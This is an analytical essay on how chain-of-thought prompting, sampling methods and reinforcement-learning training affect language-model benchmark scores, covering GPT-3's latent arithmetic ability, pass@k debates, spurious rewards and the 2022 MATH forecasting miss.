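These findings are compatible with both explanations above, because those concern the steps a model writes, not the ones it reads. But they count against the idea that the examples supply the ability. The examples seem mostly to show the model what form its output should take, as "Let's think step by step" does without any examples. Valid logic still added nine points on GSM8K, which neither explanation accounts for.

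### Where steps help and where they hurt

*To CoT or not to CoT?* (2024) compared direct and step-by-step answers from 14 models on 20 datasets and pooled earlier published results. Writing out the steps helped substantially with mathematics and logic and much less with other tasks. On MMLU, it made almost no difference unless the question or the response contained an equals sign. MMLU's original protocol did not let models write out steps, so it probably understated their ability on the mathematical questions but gave roughly accurate scores in most other subjects.

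Writing out the steps can also lower a score, sometimes for reasons that have little to do with reasoning. In a spatial test described in *Do LLMs Build World Models From Text?* (2026), a reasoning prompt raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score from 10.2% to 42.7% at one level, but at another level most of the downloadable models lost 14 to 27 points. The test required answers in JSON, a strict format that programs can read, and 11 of the 13 models produced valid JSON less often when they reasoned first. Mistral-7B's share of valid outputs fell from 70.4% to 7.3%.

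Other losses look like real errors of judgement. *BrainBench* (2026) found that longer thinking helped with questions about what a speaker intends but hurt on some questions about everyday physics, where the model sometimes abandoned a correct first answer. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) links longer deliberation to failure on tasks about what other people believe. Limiting the number of thinking tokens reduced the problem, so length itself probably causes some of the failures, though difficult questions might also cause both longer deliberation and failure.

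### What the old prompt adds now

Developers now train models on large numbers of worked solutions, so many models write out steps without being prompted. In *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured how much the prompts of 2022 still help three small models released in 2024. The table gives GSM8K scores in per cent. The last column gives the best result with worked examples from the benchmark's own training set.

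| Model | Question alone | With "Let's think step by step" | Best with worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathstral-7B | 83.8 | 86.1 | 74.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 88.6 | 90.9 | 87.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.3 | 81.4 | 80.3 |

The sentence that had raised text-davinci-002's score by 30 points raised the score of Llama, a general-purpose model, by 14. It added only about two points each for Qwen and for Mathstral, a model trained specifically for mathematics. In one problem chosen to show the difference, Llama gave a wrong answer, reasoned its way to the right number, and then returned to its first answer. Writing the steps after the answer had not helped LaMDA either.

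Worked examples lowered Mathstral's score by almost ten points. Its developers had reported 77.1% at release using such examples, less than the model scored without them. Pushkin and colleagues attribute the drop to the effort of imitating someone else's style and format. They also found that the drop almost disappeared when the examples were Mathstral's own correct solutions, which supports this explanation. *From Harm to Help* (2025) describes another problem, in which reasoning models copy steps from an example that only superficially resembles the question.

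The grading method can affect a score more than the prompt does. With one worked example, Qwen scored 3.0% when a program searched its response for the dataset's answer marker and 86.9% when it was prompted again for its final number.

Writing out the steps still helps models, although prompting them to do so has become less useful. He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, deleted the finished reasoning of downloadable models with up to 32 billion parameters and made the models answer without it. Accuracy fell by 52 to 82 percentage points on problems from MATH and AIME, an American high-school competition. Shuffling the sentences of the reasoning did not lower accuracy, but shuffling its individual tokens lowered it as much as deleting all the reasoning.

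### Which scores were too low?

Wei and colleagues concluded that step-by-step prompting helps most when a task is hard and takes several steps, the model is large, and scores under ordinary prompts have risen little with model size. On GSM8K, PaLM's answer-only score rose by only 13 points from the smallest version to the largest, and writing out the steps helped a great deal. On CommonsenseQA, the answer-only score rose by 58 points, and writing out the steps made little difference.

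The rule has exceptions even in the data it is based on. On AQuA, a set of multiple-choice algebra problems, LaMDA's answer-only scores stayed between 22% and 26% at every size. The largest version seems to meet all three conditions, but writing out the steps lowered its score from 25.5% to 20.6%.

A forecaster could have known part of this before 2022. Anyone could count the steps in a GSM8K problem, and Wei and colleagues cite work from 2021 in which models predicted the output of computer programs better when they worked step by step than when they answered directly. This evidence justified allowing for a larger upward surprise on multi-step arithmetic than on everyday knowledge. It wasn't enough to predict the size of the gain, because a flat scaling curve looks the same whether a model has a hidden ability or lacks it.

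For a score published today, it is more useful to check whether the protocol let the model write freely before answering, and whether worked examples or a strict answer format interfered.

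## Was the ability already in GPT-3 before researchers published the method?

Some of the ability was already in GPT-3. In July 2020, weeks after OpenAI first gave outsiders access to the model, players of a text game got it to solve arithmetic problems by having a character explain the steps. Wei and colleagues published the first version of their paper on chain-of-thought prompting 18 months later, in January 2022. But the best-known scores of 2022 came from newer models, and the 2020 version of GPT-3 gained much less from the same prompts.

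### Arithmetic in a text game

In AI Dungeon, the player types what their character says or does, and a language model continues the story. One of the game's models, Dragon, was a version of GPT-3. *NN Inner Monologue* (2021), by Gwern, a pseudonymous early user of GPT-3, reports that Dragon failed at most simple arithmetic, such as multiplication, when players asked for the answer directly, but did better when they set up a fictional dialogue in which a character worked through the problem.

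Players posted screenshots on 4chan, an anonymous message board. Gwern's *‘inner monologue (AI)’ directory* lists several of these screenshots from 2020, including one in which Lilly, a character from the visual novel *Katawa Shoujo*, does arithmetic. It also lists a tweet of 17 July 2020 reporting that GPT-3 could be taught to check possible answers one after another.

A screenshot shows that the model produced a right answer once, but not how often the player had asked for a different continuation. Someone who knows the answer and keeps asking until it appears is measuring something like pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right.

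Zach Robertson's post on the forum LessWrong shows more of the work involved. Robertson wanted GPT-3 to add up a list of numbers recursively, by adding the first number to the sum of the rest. GPT-3 explained the first step badly, then recovered when Robertson prompted it again. Robertson then ran two copies, one to pick out the first number and the other to keep a running total. The model managed small additions but struggled with large ones, and during a full run Robertson had to retry twice because it had given no usable answer. Robertson reported being tempted to quit several times because the prompts were so hard to find.

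It is unclear how much of this ability was GPT-3's, because Robertson divided up the task and passed results from one copy of the model to the other. One reader warned that the most widely shared examples would tend to be the ones where the human's contribution was hardest to see. Still, GPT-3 did the additions itself, and a program could have passed the results between copies.

On 17 July 2020, Gwern tweeted the general lesson that "sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence." Gwern added that in most cases where GPT-3 had seemed to fail, a different prompt or different sampling settings eventually worked. The tweet had about 100,000 views that month, by Twitter's count. The maxim may not hold for every kind of score, but the idea that GPT-3's first results could understate its abilities was already public in 2020.

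*The Atlantic* retold the story in April 2026 under the headline "How 4chan Gamers Accidentally Invented AI Reasoning". According to a summary by Lara Translate, *The Strange Origin of AI's 'Reasoning' Abilities*, the article credits the anonymous players and Robertson. The date, game and method match the traces from 2020. "Invented" is an overstatement, because researchers had been training models to write out solutions to algebra problems since at least 2017. The players discovered that GPT-3 would do something similar without further training.

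### What reached print in 2021

Two academic papers came close to the method in 2021. In one, Reynolds and McDonell suggested the prompt "Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps" for simple arithmetic. Kojima and colleagues note that Reynolds and McDonell treated it as an example for one task and did not measure how well it worked. When Kojima's team measured it in 2022, text-davinci-002 scored 72.2% on MultiArith, a set of multi-step word problems, 6.5 points less than with "Let's think step by step". So a prompt that gave most of the gain was already in print in 2021, though this test was on a later model.

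Wei and colleagues cited Reynolds and McDonell in January 2022, but only for the point that results depend on a prompt's wording. They described their own work as the first to use prompting to show that large off-the-shelf models could reason. The players' screenshots and the 2021 prompt make that claim hard to accept if it means they had the idea first, but it is much stronger if it means they were the first to measure it systematically.

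The other paper, by Nye and colleagues, appeared in late 2021. In it, models wrote intermediate results on a "scratchpad" while they evaluated mathematical expressions or worked out what a Python program would do. This closely resembles chain-of-thought prompting, but most of the success came from fine-tuning. Nye's team also tried giving examples in the prompt, which Kojima and colleagues report worked less well. The results were good evidence that models could learn to use written steps, but weaker evidence that a model already on sale would use them if asked.

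### One name, several models

The oldest model that papers called GPT-3 in 2022 was davinci, which Kojima and colleagues list as the original GPT-3 of 2020. They tested it on MultiArith alongside two versions trained to follow instructions, text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002. Wang and colleagues tested two versions of Codex with the same eight worked examples.

The table gives scores in per cent, with one answer per question. A dash means that neither team reported a figure.

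| Model | MultiArith, answers only | MultiArith, "Let's think step by step" | MultiArith, worked steps | GSM8K, worked steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| davinci (original GPT-3) | 8.1 | 19.0 | 44.3 | – |
| text-davinci-001 | 14.0 | 47.8 | 36.8 | – |
| code-davinci-001 | – | – | 59.5 | 14.6 |
| text-davinci-002 | 33.8 | 78.7 | 93.0 | 48.7 |
| code-davinci-002 | – | – | 96.2 | 60.1 |

Prompting with worked steps raised the original model's score on MultiArith from 8.1% to 44.3%. The ability to solve another 36% of these problems was therefore latent in 2020, meaning that a prompt could bring it out. The smaller versions of the original GPT-3 showed no similar gain. The version with 6.7 billion parameters scored 6.3% with worked steps.

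The best prompt also changed from one version to the next. Worked examples helped davinci much more than the added sentence did, but the added sentence helped text-davinci-001 more. The two models' best scores were about the same, at 44.3% and 47.8%. The first round of instruction training seems to have had more effect on which prompt worked best than on how well the model could do. A tester who tried only the added sentence would have concluded that this training had more than doubled the model's ability.

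The larger jump came with text-davinci-002. Between davinci with answer-only examples and text-davinci-002 with worked steps, the score on MultiArith rose by 84.9 points. In the notation used earlier, let m₀ be davinci and m₁ text-davinci-002, and let e₀ be the answer-only prompt and e₁ the prompt with steps. The rise then has three parts:

- S(m₀, e₁) − S(m₀, e₀) = 44.3 − 8.1 = 36.2 points from the prompt on the old model;
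- S(m₁, e₀) − S(m₀, e₀) = 33.8 − 8.1 = 25.7 points from the new model with the old prompt;
- the remaining 23.0 points, which appear only when the new model gets the new prompt.

About 43% of the rise was therefore available in 2020. The prompt raised text-davinci-002's score by 59.2 points, and crediting that whole gain to the GPT-3 of 2020 would overstate the older model's latent ability by 23 points.

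Kojima's team gives no GSM8K score for davinci, the original GPT-3 from 2020, but LaMDA's results allow an estimate. Wei and colleagues reported in the first version of their paper that the two models had comparable results. With worked steps, LaMDA scored 45.0% on MultiArith, almost the same as the 44.3% that Kojima's team later measured for davinci. On GSM8K, a harder test, worked steps raised LaMDA's score from about 6% to about 15%. Davinci would thus also have scored about 15%, not the roughly 47% usually cited for GPT-3. By this estimate, davinci with one answer per question could have achieved only about a fifth of the rise from 6% to text-davinci-002's 48.7%.

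Majority voting would have raised davinci's scores. Wang and colleagues found that a vote over 40 samples raised code-davinci-001 from 14.6% to 23.4% on GSM8K and from 59.5% to 82.7% on MultiArith. LaMDA, whose starting scores were closer to davinci's, gained about 11 points on GSM8K and 24 on MultiArith. With similar gains, davinci would have solved about a quarter of the GSM8K problems and two-thirds of the MultiArith problems. The best earlier MultiArith result that Wang's team lists is 60.5%, from a system built for word problems. The original GPT-3 could probably have beaten that in the summer of 2020 if anyone had thought to sample 40 solutions to each problem and take the most common answer.

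### Two tests of language

Prompts also changed the original GPT-3's results outside arithmetic. The Word in Context test asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. In OpenAI's paper, GPT-3 scored about 50%, no better than chance. By the end of 2020, a prompt by Brockman, listed in the *‘inner monologue (AI)’ directory*, had reached 69% on the test's development questions, which researchers use while adjusting their methods. Choosing a prompt by its score on those questions can inflate the score, but probably not by 19 points, so GPT-3 could probably make some of these distinctions. It was still well behind the best specialised systems, which scored about 85%.

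Translation is a smaller case. In its paper, OpenAI had tested GPT-3 on French-to-English translation with ten solved examples. Reynolds and McDonell found that GPT-3 did better with no examples, when the prompt simply labelled one line as French and the next as English. GPT-3 may have done worse with examples because it treated them as text to continue rather than as a demonstration. Neither case needed a newer model, so both are cleaner evidence about the GPT-3 of 2020 than the famous GSM8K scores.

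### Nineteen months

A common version of the story exaggerates and simplifies the surprise. In his note *Chain-of-thought reasoning* (2024), Andy Matuschak points out that the GPT-3 paper came out 19 months before Wei and colleagues' paper, and concludes that a publicly released model was far more capable than people had thought. He adds that reliable evaluation before release may not be possible.

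The interval is about right, but some users knew within weeks that GPT-3 could do more arithmetic than its first scores suggested. They hadn't measured the improvement, so a forecaster couldn't tell from their screenshots whether writing out the steps would add two points to a test score or forty.

"Publicly released" also overstates how open GPT-3 was in the summer of 2020. OpenAI was granting access to a trial service, and many people could reach the model more easily through AI Dungeon. Nobody could have measured GPT-3's score on GSM8K that summer, because Cobbe and colleagues didn't publish the test until October 2021. MultiArith dates from 2015, so the comparison on that test was possible from the start.

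The answer depends mostly on which models researchers tested. Kojima and colleagues note that OpenAI fine-tuned text-davinci-002 on data running up to June 2021, a year after the GPT-3 paper, so that model's ability can't have gone unrecognised since 2020. PaLM was new in 2022, and researchers tried step-by-step prompts on it almost at once. In these models, the ability went unrecognised for months at most.

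A weaker version of the claim about evaluation still holds. An answer-only test of the original GPT-3 on MultiArith would have produced a score one-fifth as high as its score with worked steps, and OpenAI's testers had no standard procedure for detecting the difference.

### Did the delay matter?

Some people in the field doubt that the idea's slow spread did any harm. They argue that writing out the steps is an obvious thing to try on a mathematics problem, that laboratories had discussed it many times, and that it became popular once models were good enough to benefit. Others answer that the idea long stayed within a small circle around AI Dungeon, and that laboratories improved their models substantially once it was public and they began training on written steps.

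The scores mostly support those who doubt that the original GPT-3 already had the ability. With chain-of-thought prompts, it solved about 15% of GSM8K problems, too few for a useful product that solves school word problems. The same prompts produced much higher scores on text-davinci-002 and PaLM.

Published papers also show that laboratories were close to the idea by late 2021. Cobbe and colleagues trained models on written solutions that autumn, before chain-of-thought prompting was well known, and the scratchpad paper followed within weeks. Maarten Bosma co-wrote both the scratchpad paper and the first chain-of-thought paper, so at least one researcher brought experience from one project to the other.

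None of this shows what laboratories were discussing in 2020. The claim that they already knew about the method relies on people's memories, and there are no dated results to compare with the players' screenshots. Researchers could also have measured the 36-point gain on MultiArith from the summer of 2020, and a published figure would have given others a reason to try the prompt on every new model.

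The delay in publishing the method probably did little to hold back the best systems and more to mislead people who could see only published scores. A laboratory that had privately tried step-by-step prompts could allow for their effect when it planned its next model, while an outside forecaster in 2021 had only a few screenshots, an untested prompt and answer-only scores that barely rose with model size.

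## Does training a model to reason reveal old abilities or add new ones?

Training a model to reason does some of both: it reveals old abilities and adds new ones. In the small open models that researchers have studied most, the gain on mathematics tests came mainly from solutions the base model could already produce, but not reliably.

OpenAI's o1 in 2024 and DeepSeek-R1 in 2025 popularised an alternative to the chain-of-thought prompts of 2022. Developers use reinforcement learning to change the model's weights so that it reasons at length without a special prompt. If this training only increases how often the model produces solutions it could already find, a forecaster could have estimated the effect by testing the base model more thoroughly, but no such test would have been enough if the training teaches new skills.

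### Rewarding right answers

The training needs questions whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems with numerical answers or programming tasks with tests. In a common version called GRPO, the model writes a group of solutions to one question, and the program gives solution i a reward rᵢ of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Each solution then gets an "advantage":

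Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward in the group) / (standard deviation of rewards in the group)

An update to the weights makes solutions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If two of eight solutions are right, each right one has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all eight are wrong, none is better than the mean, so the model learns nothing from the question. A model that solves a question once in 1,000 attempts will fail all eight attempts about 99% of the time, so the method works mainly on questions that the base model already solves sometimes.

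A language model gives almost any sequence of tokens some tiny probability, so in the strictest sense every correct solution is latent in every model. The dispute is about whether the base model can find a solution in a realistic number of attempts, such as a few hundred.

### Why the base model catches up

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with their trained versions using pass@k, the share of questions that a model solves at least once in k attempts. The base version of Qwen2.5-7B solved 10.2% of a set of olympiad-level problems with one attempt and 69.1% within 256 attempts. After 450 rounds of training, the model solved 28.3% with one attempt but only 63.9% within 256.

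For example, suppose a test has two questions, and the base model solves question A in 30% of attempts and question B in 2%. Training raises A to 90% but lowers B to 0.1%. The table gives the average chance of solving a question at least once.

| Attempts per question | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 45% |
| 5 | 46% | 50% |
| 7 | 52% | 50% |
| 100 | 93% | 55% |

The trained model does much better with one attempt. With many attempts, the base model does better, because both models are almost certain to solve A and the base model is more likely to solve B. Training can make the model less likely to solve B because most groups of eight attempts at B contain no right answer to reinforce, while the updates from A push the model towards the style of solution that works on A.

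Yue and colleagues found the same pattern in programming, where lucky guesses are unlikely because a program has to pass every test. In math, the trained 7-billion-parameter model solved 19 of the 30 AIME 2024 questions at least once, and the base model solved those 19 and four more. The researchers concluded that the base model's abilities set the limit on what this training could achieve.

The evidence that the base model catches up is stronger than the evidence that training narrows what a model can do. Of six models trained with different algorithms, three scored slightly above the base model's 69.1% on the olympiad problems and three slightly below. The score dropped clearly, to 63.9%, only with longer training.

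### Better sampling without training

If training mostly makes good existing solutions more frequent, a better way of sampling might do the same. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tested this by drawing whole responses with probability proportional to

p(x)^α,

where p(x) is the base model's probability for response x and α is 4. This favours responses that the model already considers likely.

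Lowering the temperature has a similar effect, but only one token at a time. Suppose a model starts a solution with step A 40% of the time and step B 60% of the time. A always leads to the same solution, while B leads to two different solutions, each with an overall probability of 30%. At a temperature of ¼, the model picks A only 16% of the time, because B is the more likely first step. With Karan and Du's rule, it picks A 61% of the time, because A leads to the most likely complete solution.

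Nobody can calculate p(x)^α for every possible response, so their program approximates the rule. It repeatedly picks a random point in a draft, has the model rewrite everything after it, and accepts or rejects the new version based on both versions' probabilities. This takes about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling but needs no answer key.

On MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH, the method raised the base version of Qwen2.5-7B from 49.8% to 70.6%, compared with 74.0% after reinforcement learning. On a programming test, the base model scored 62.2% with the method and the trained model scored 56.1%, although the latter had been trained only on mathematics. The comparison is less informative for a third model, Phi-3.5-mini, because training raised its MATH-500 score by less than a point, probably more because of the training run than because of the limits of reinforcement learning.

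Fine-tuning on a few examples gives more ambiguous evidence. In *s1* (2025), Muennighoff and colleagues turned a Qwen model into a strong reasoner with only about 1,000 questions and worked solutions. That seems too few to teach competition mathematics from scratch, which suggests that the model already had much of the ability. But a stronger model from Google wrote the solutions, and this kind of training, known as distillation, can add abilities. Yue and colleagues found that a distilled 7-billion-parameter model stayed well ahead of its base model however many attempts both had.

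### Lucky guesses and new solutions

Pass@k gives credit for a right answer even if the reasoning is nonsense. Answers on AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) therefore counts an attempt as successful only if both its answer and its reasoning are correct. The paper compares a 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model with a trained version, using a smaller reasoning model to check each solution several times.

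By this stricter measure, the trained model stayed ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 up to 1,024 attempts. The 2025 result is more convincing because that exam took place after the base model's training data ended. The advantage was less clear on MATH-500 and another older competition set, and there was none on a test with many physics problems.

How much this changes the conclusion depends on the checker, because it might mark a valid but badly written base-model solution as wrong. Yue's team had checked some of the hardest solved questions by hand. The base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such questions on GSM8K and, excluding one unclear case, for five of six on AIME 2024. Lucky guesses probably inflate the base model's results on AIME, but they don't explain the whole crossover.

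Longer and more varied training may also produce new abilities. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu and colleagues trained a model for much longer than usual. According to the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), the range of problems the model could solve kept growing for some difficult programming tasks and unfamiliar problems but levelled off for others. Yue's team saw coverage shrink with longer training on mathematics alone, so variety may matter as much as length.

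*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) offers a reason why overall pass@k could fall even while a model learns something new. Ordinary training spends many updates on questions the model can already solve, which makes its answers less varied. The paper followed questions that the base model had failed 256 times, and training made some solvable. Luck can account for part of such a change. If a model solves a question once in 1,000 attempts on average, it will fail all 256 attempts about 77% of the time, and it would then have a 23% chance of solving the question in a second batch of 256 without any training.

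A second experiment in the same paper avoids this problem because it compared scores on whole benchmarks. Training only on questions with no successes in eight attempts raised pass@256 above the base model's, presumably because later attempts sometimes produced successes the model could learn from. Training on easier questions could lower pass@256.

Tools may make new abilities more likely, because a model can use the result of one search to decide on the next. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, gave a model 64 attempts at each of 100 questions that needed two searches in sequence. After reinforcement learning, the model solved five questions it hadn't solved before and failed one it had. A split at least that uneven would arise by chance about 22% of the time. The counts were the same for 100 questions that needed two separate searches.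 The combined split is ten to two, and one at least that uneven would arise by chance about 4% of the time. On MATH-500 problems without tools, the model gained three questions and lost three.

Some of the disagreement comes from treating "old" and "new" as the only options. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that training makes individual steps more reliable, which makes long solutions feasible. A model that is 70% reliable per step can already do every step, but it completes a 20-step solution only about once in 1,250 attempts. Even 256 attempts would usually all fail, so for practical purposes the model can't solve the problem. If training raises reliability to 95% per step, the model succeeds more than a third of the time.

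### Gains from random rewards

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, given regardless of its answers, raised its MATH-500 score by 21.4 points. Training with correct rewards raised it by 29.1 points. Because the random rewards contained no information about which answers were right, the model can't have learned any mathematics from them.

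*Spurious Rewards* traces the effect to a detail of GRPO called clipping, which limits how far one update can move a token's probability. With a limit of 20%, a token at 0.85 could rise to 1.02 before clipping takes effect, but no probability can exceed 1, so only the lower limit of 0.68 matters. Under random rewards, the upward and downward pushes then no longer cancel out, and the model becomes more likely to do what it already tended to do. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues reproduced the drift in a much simpler setting with two equally good options. GRPO came to favour whichever option the model had initially preferred, while a standard algorithm did not.

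Two papers give different explanations of what the model already tended to do. *Spurious Rewards* points to Qwen's habit of reasoning in computer code. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, point to contamination, meaning that test questions had been in the training data. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and gave the right answer in 53.6%. The figures for Llama-3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4% respectively. On a test published after Qwen's release, Qwen did not reproduce the rest of any problem word for word.

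The team then generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have seen. Training with correct rewards steadily improved Qwen, while random rewards gave no reliable gain. With correct rewards, Qwen surpassed the best of 16 attempts by its untrained version. This is some evidence of a real improvement in ability, although the untrained version might have done better with more attempts.

Contamination is a good explanation for much of the MATH-500 result, but it may not be the only one. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the debate, notes that the gains largely vanished on AIME 2025 and that Llama models improved little or got worse. It also cites work that found gains from random rewards in some non-Qwen models and concluded that the clipping effect was too small to explain them. As of October 2026, the review described the question as open.

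### Baselines that were too low

Some of the reported gains came from testing the base model badly. A chat template uses markers to separate the user's text from the model's. Base models have had no training in conversation, so these markers can make them perform worse. Using greedy decoding, Wu and colleagues measured Qwen2.5-Math-7B at 50.6% on MATH-500 with the template and 72.2% without it, a difference of 21.6 points. Training with random rewards had added almost exactly as much. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, by the team behind the random-reward experiment, describes a "spurious prompt" that raised the same model's score by 19.4% over the default prompt.

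Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the base-model scores in seven popular reinforcement-learning papers with scores from the models' developers and from standardised tests. Most of the papers had substantially understated the base model's score, and in several cases the trained model scored below a properly tested base model. Better prompts and sampling settings alone could have matched the reported gains.

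A weakness of their comparison is that the trained models and base models were tested under different settings. Better settings might have raised the trained models' scores too, and Chandak and colleagues asked researchers to release their trained models so that others could check. But the burden of proof is on anyone claiming a new reasoning ability, and a gain that disappears with a better prompt is poor evidence for one.

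Low baselines can also spread from paper to paper. *Sample Where You Struggle* (2026), which refines Karan and Du's sampling method, takes its base-model scores from their paper instead of measuring them again.

### What a harder test would have predicted

We can work out how much of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's gain on MATH-500 from reinforcement learning a forecaster could have found in the base model. The scores below come from Karan and Du, except the one without a chat template, which comes from Wu and colleagues.

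| Model and method | Score | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, ordinary sampling | 49.6% | – |
| Base model, low temperature | 69.0% | 67% |
| Base model, greedy decoding, no chat template | 72.2% | 78% |
| Base model, Karan and Du's sampling | 74.8% | 87% |
| After reinforcement learning | 78.5% | 100% |

A forecast that the trained model would match the base model's ordinary score would have been 29 points too low. Scoring the base model at a lower temperature would have cut the error to less than 10 points without using more compute. These shares are probably near the high end of what to expect, because the model had seen many of the questions and the training run was small.

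Pass@k is a worse guide to the size of a gain. On the olympiad problems, the base model's pass@256 was 69.1%, but after 450 rounds of training the model reached only 28.3% with one attempt. All six algorithms that Yue and colleagues compared left a gap of more than 40 points. A high pass@256 means training has plenty of correct solutions to reinforce, but it doesn't predict how many questions the trained model will solve reliably.

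Developers now use this kind of test themselves. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports using pass@k with many attempts to judge base models on hard problems, because single results vary too much and formatting errors are common. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) proposes random-reward training as a probe. This training barely helped versions of a model from early in its original training, but some runs on later versions reached high accuracy. On an uncontaminated test, a large gain from random rewards would suggest that the model already had the ability.

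Most of this evidence comes from models with at most 32 billion parameters and from training runs far smaller than those at leading labs. For a short run on familiar mathematics, a forecaster can reasonably start from the base model's best score under good prompting and sampling, then add a few points. The forecast needs a much wider upper tail for long training on varied tasks, distillation from a stronger model, or work with tools, because the base model's failures are then weaker evidence of what the trained model can do.

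## How much of the 2022 surprise on the MATH test came from prompting?

Prompting and voting produced a large part of the surprise, but extra training produced more. In June 2022 the best score on MATH rose from 6.9% to 50.3%. Paid forecasters had expected 12.7%. The new score came from Minerva, a version of PaLM that Google had trained further on mathematical text. The extra training added 24.8 points to PaLM's score of 8.8%, and taking a majority vote over step-by-step solutions added another 16.7.

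### Four forecasts

Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor and one of the creators of MATH, commissioned the forecasts through Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate predictions. The contest ran from August to the end of September 2021. Its 60 to 70 participants gave probability distributions for the best score on each of four benchmarks at the end of June in 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. Two were MATH and MMLU. The third, Something Something v2, tests video recognition, and the fourth tests whether a model can still classify images from the CIFAR-10 collection that have been altered to fool it.

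The table gives the combined forecasts and the results for June 2022, in per cent.

| Benchmark | Forecast | Result | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7 | 50.3 | +37.6 |
| MMLU | 57.1 | 67.5 | +10.4 |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0 | 75.3 | +2.3 |
| CIFAR-10, altered images | 70.4 | 66.6 | −3.8 |

The results for MATH and MMLU, the two tests of language models, fell outside the forecasters' 90% credible intervals. The other two results fell inside, and progress on altered images was slower than predicted, so the forecasters weren't too cautious about AI in general.

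The forecasters had expected scores on MATH of 21% in 2023, 31% in 2024 and 52% in 2025, so the result came about three years early. Steinhardt had thought even these forecasts were surprisingly high.

Hypermind's software may have made the intervals too narrow, because it limited how wide a distribution could be on some questions. Eli Lifland, one of the contestants, complained about this at the time. But Lifland hadn't reached the limit on the MATH question, and later gave a 90% chance that the actual result, 50.3%, would have been above the 95th percentile of a forecast made without the limit. On MMLU, Lifland gave a 40% chance that a wider distribution would have included the result. The limit might explain the miss on MMLU, but it is unlikely to explain the one on MATH.

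The money was also modest, averaging about $20 per person per question. Steinhardt had separately paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record and a particular interest in AI, about $2,500 to forecast the best MATH score in 2026. The group used software that put no limit on the distribution. The 50.3% score was at about the 75th percentile of its forecast, so the group had given only about a 25% chance of a higher score even by 2026.

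### What forecasters could read in 2021

The paper that introduced MATH gave little reason to expect a jump. The 6.9% record came from a 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2 that Hendrycks and colleagues had fine-tuned. GPT-3, more than 100 times as large, scored 5.2% with a few solved examples in its prompt.

Making GPT-2 15 times larger raised its score from 5.4% to 6.9%, or about 1.3 points for each tenfold increase in size. At that rate, reaching 40% would take another 26 tenfold increases, to about 10³⁵ parameters. The paper gave the same figure, called that size impractical, and said that large gains would need new algorithms.

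Extrapolating the same trend gives a score of about 10% for a model with PaLM's 540 billion parameters, and PaLM scored 8.8%. The extrapolation therefore predicted fairly well how a larger model would do without special training, and by that standard the forecasters' 12.7% was too high.

Hendrycks and colleagues also had models write out a solution before answering, and accuracy fell. So in September 2021, the published evidence on MATH counted against step-by-step answers. Wei and colleagues released their first results on chain-of-thought prompting four months later.

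One result did point towards Minerva. After training on a large collection of mathematics exercises, a model with 0.1 billion parameters did about as well as a fine-tuned model 130 times its size. This suggests that training on more mathematical text could improve performance in a way that adding parameters could not.

The best score on LAMBADA, an earlier test of predicting the last word of a passage, had also risen quickly, from 7.3% to 49% within a year of the test's release. When few people have worked on a test, a low best score is weak evidence that scores will stay low.

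### From 8.8% to 50.3%

In *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022) made Minerva by continuing to train three finished PaLM models. About 95% of the new training text was technical, split evenly between scientific papers and web pages containing mathematics. The largest model trained on 26 billion tokens of the new text.

They then gave PaLM and Minerva the same prompt of four MATH problems with worked solutions. The table gives the scores in per cent. The votes used 256 samples per problem for the two smaller models and 64 for the largest.

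| Parameters | PaLM, one answer | Minerva, one answer | Minerva, vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 1.5 | 14.1 | 25.4 |
| 62 billion | 4.4 | 27.6 | 43.4 |
| 540 billion | 8.8 | 33.6 | 50.3 |

The smallest Minerva beat the largest PaLM, so the extra training raised the score more than a 60-fold increase in size did. In *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023*, written soon after the result, Steinhardt estimated that making the model 8.7 times larger added about 7 points, the difference between the last two rows with majority voting for both models. That estimate may be too low, because the largest model got only about a quarter as much extra training as the middle one.

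For the largest model, training accounts for 60% of the 41.5-point rise and voting for 40%. As with the GPT-3 models, though, the split depends on the order in which the changes are counted. Lewkowycz and colleagues don't give a voting score for the original PaLM on MATH. Voting multiplied Minerva's scores by 1.5 to 1.8, and the same factors would have raised PaLM's score from 8.8% to between 13% and 16%. By this estimate, voting alone would have added 4 to 7 points and training alone 24.8, while the remaining 10 to 12 points required both.

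Minerva would still have beaten the forecast by 20.9 points without the vote. PaLM, which lacked Minerva's extra training, would probably also have beaten it with a vote, but by about 3 points at most.

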